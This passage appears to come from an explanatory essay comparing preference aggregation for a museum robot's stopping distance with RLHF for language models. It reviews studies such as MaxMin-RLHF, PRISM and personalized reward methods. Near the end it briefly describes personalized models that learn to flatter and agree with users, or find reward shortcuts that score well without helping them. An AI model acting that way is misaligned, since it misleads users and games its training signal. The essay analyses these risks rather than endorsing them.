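The winner changes to 120 cm, although nobody's wishes have changed, because 120 cm easily beats its two near-copies. Yet 100 cm still beats each of the other three distances by three votes to two. Borda counts can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among their known failures.

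The new winner causes less discomfort, but only by luck. Near-copies are far more common among answers than among distances, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works only as well as the developer's measure of how similar two answers are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can also benefit from lying about their preferences when a Borda count is used. With four distances on offer, the visitor who wants 70 cm can pretend to prefer 122 and 124 cm to 120 cm. The Borda count of 120 cm then falls to 53%, and the robot stops at 100 cm, which this visitor prefers.

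Losing information about how strongly people feel can do more harm in a chatbot's answer than in where a robot stands. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Users from well-off families prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users, a pooled reward favours leaving the grant out. The majority gets a slightly shorter answer, while some of the other students may never learn how they could afford college.

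Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from people's choices alone. Ratings would help, because a model fitted to them learns that average. But ratings bring back the problem that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

### Protecting the smaller group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly a reward model trained on pooled preferences can predict a minority's choices. They had GPT-4 simulate the choices of two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

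Their alternative resembles the minimax rule, applied to groups instead of individuals. The software starts with two reward models and assigns each person to the one that better predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it and repeats the process. This sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model then trains, at each step, on the reward of whichever group is currently worse off.

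For the smaller group, the resulting answers beat the original model's answers 60% of the time, compared with 45% for answers trained on the ten-to-one pooled reward. The larger group did no worse than with the pooled reward (57.5% against 55%). These figures are imprecise because the test used only 50 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the smaller group did better than with the pooled reward in all three pairs of groups tested.

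The simulated groups were distinct enough to sort without error, but real people rarely are. The rule also has to compare scores between groups, so if one group simply marks every answer harshly, the software will treat it as worse off and keep prioritizing it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different kind of caution, using data in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, the pooled reward model scored the dangerous answer higher 25% of the time. They then estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of its range. In the better of two versions, this reduced the rate to 13% and lowered accuracy at predicting which ordinary answers people found helpful only from 68% to 66%. Caution had little effect on ordinary answers because the range was wide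 mainly where helpfulness and safety conflicted, whereas keeping a robot well back from everybody has drawbacks in nearly every encounter.

Treating groups equally isn't enough. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. They combined the countries' rewards by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by giving more weight to countries that had done badly so far. With some ways of scoring the predictions, this weighting reached about 0.99 on a fairness index that is 1 when every country has the same reward. A model that served every country equally badly would also score 1, so the index is useful only alongside the rewards. The rewards under this weighting stayed competitive with those from the other methods.

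### Whose choices the data record

A robot tested only in Mainz would stop too close for many people in Kyoto, and a language model trained on the preferences of one group can likewise suit other groups poorly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose the topic of each conversation, rated answers from up to four models on a slider, and continued with the model they had rated highest.

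No model suited a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of its four-way comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Larger groups usually chose better, and a group of 100 men tended to choose worse for everyone else than a representative group did. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than 100 representative Americans, but worse for people who weren't white, a loss that an average over everybody would have hidden.

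The models are now obsolete, and all the participants were English-speaking online workers, so the exact rankings matter little. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because even people who asked nearly the same question differed.

Asking everyone about everything is expensive, so developers often have another model guess some people's choices. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies which guesses to replace with real answers. Its method favours comparisons where the guess is probably wrong and people whose preferences are poorly represented in the data. A developer can also give priority to a chosen group. Models trained with real answers for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75 to 86% of the accuracy lost by training on guesses alone. However, the "real" answers came from synthetic characters, and people's answers may be harder to guess.

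A museum could similarly ask its one question only of the visitors whom the default is likely to suit worst, but it can't tell who they are when they walk in. A chatbot with a record of earlier conversations has a better chance of identifying such users.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

Group rewards brought a modest gain in one recent experiment, as group distances did. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) deals with groups that are harder to please than others. A common training method compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers in the same batch, which can give too little weight to the preferences of a group whose rewards are usually low. The paper's method instead compares the reward with the average that the same group has given in the past.

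Researchers sorted about 6,000 film viewers into groups by profile and had a model pick each viewer's next film from four candidates. It was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the standard method. The gain is small, but these groups, unlike those in a table of distances by nationality, came from data about the viewers themselves.

Methods that learn a separate reward for each person usually learn shared features, such as brevity or detail, from everyone's choices and then estimate each person's weights for those features. Kalra and colleagues' method did much the same for robot movements.

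*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows that this is efficient when the users' weights together cover every feature that could change somebody's best answer. If nobody in the data cares about a feature, the software can't learn to recognise it from their choices. The total loss from poor recommendations eventually stops growing if the condition holds, but otherwise grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The differences between people that make a single distance work poorly therefore also make this kind of learning possible.

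In Kang's simulation of ten users and ten features, nearly all the mistakes came early. But the simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user, and the simulated users behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Kang also cites a 2025 study by Rezk and others in which methods without personalization often matched or outperformed personalized ones.

Predicting an individual's choices was still hard in April 2026, when *Personalized RewardBench* was published. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in all three domains, where guessing would give about 50%. Size alone didn't help, since a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in every domain than one with 7 billion from the same family.

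### Where the comparison with distance holds

| Feature | Robot's distance | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | one | many |
| Shape of preferences | usually a single peak | often several good answers, sometimes cycles |
| Feedback | within seconds | sometimes months later, or never |
| Who is affected | the visitor and people nearby | the user and anyone the answer concerns |
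| What people disagree about | comfort | comfort, values and facts |

**Dimensions.** Answers have no natural order, so a set of them has no 75th percentile. The newsvendor formula therefore applies only to single properties such as length. If readers dislike an answer that is 100 words too long more than one that is 100 words too short, the best length is below the median length they want. Daniels's warning about the average man matters more here than it did for the robot, because answers vary in length, tone, difficulty and many other ways.

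Visitors who want 90 and 150 cm can compromise on 120 cm, but an answer halfway between two moral views may satisfy nobody. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which every answer loses to another, as they did for the three visitors who disagreed about a hovering robot. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for such cases called a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no answer would beat the lottery's pick by majority on average. In the simplest three-way cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so for the five visitors the robot would stop at 100 cm whatever other distances the museum offered. The lottery still ignores how strongly people feel.

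People may also find several answers equally good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent, which could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people per question, and could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Training on a single winner would discard all but one of these answers.

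That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two accepted answers. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer, but the figure doesn't show that they agree on which ones. Even so, asking people which answer is better can't reveal that they would accept both. Developers should also ask which answers are acceptable, much as a designer who cares only about getting within 15 cm should look for a band of distances instead of a peak.

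**Feedback.** A visitor knows immediately whether the robot is too close, but a student who likes a language model's confident answer about college funding may not discover for a year that it was wrong, and may never trace the problem back to that answer. Shrinkage still helps when a user has given only a few noisy ratings, but it can't correct a bias towards answers that sound good, just as it couldn't correct for visitors' politeness. When advice has delayed effects, developers need to check what happened later.

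Many of a language model's answers affect people outside the conversation, just as the distance two people keep in an epidemic affects other people. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about a colleague may be delighted with a draft that treats the colleague unfairly. The questions of whose interest a preference serves and whom it harms apply to answers as well as to distances, though a chatbot usually has only one side of the story.

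**Facts and values.** Someone who finds 90 cm comfortable can't be wrong about that in the way they could be wrong about a vaccine. This makes a strong case for adapting an answer's style to people's preferences, but a weak one for adapting its facts. PRISM's participants seem to make a similar distinction. They rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement, but the importance of a model sharing their values at only 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

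### How far to personalize

The best argument for personalization is that a pooled reward can fail a small group almost completely. Even the most popular model in PRISM was most Americans' second choice or worse. Giving people short answers or examples from Malaysian life when they want them harms nobody. Refusing such requests for the sake of uniformity would impose the majority's taste for no good reason.

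Personalization can also turn into flattery. If a user rates agreement highly, the system learns to agree, and its later answers make the user more confident of being right. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for individual rewards, warns that a reward trained only on someone's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences. It adds that having little data per person makes it easier for a model to find shortcuts that score well without giving the user what they want. Kirk and colleagues raise a related worry about people who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can harm them.

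Both personalizing and aggregating preferences may narrow the information people get. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization may reinforce what people already think. They also describe how training hard on one pooled reward makes a model's answers less varied for everybody. Personal rewards could preserve a range of views across the population even if each user sees fewer of them, whereas a pooled reward may show everyone the same few. A personalized chatbot could reduce the reinforcement by occasionally offering a view the user hasn't asked for, as the robot occasionally offers to come closer.

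Harm to third parties needs a firmer limit, because the people harmed don't rate the answers. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining each personal reward with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe answers. The safety model is an output filter, like the rule that the robot keeps the same distance for all guides.

A shared limit still applies one rule to people who disagree, so developers again have to decide whose preferences count when they set it. They can reduce the disagreement by keeping the limit narrow. Far more people would accept a ban on helping to harass a named person than a ban on arguing for one side of a political issue.
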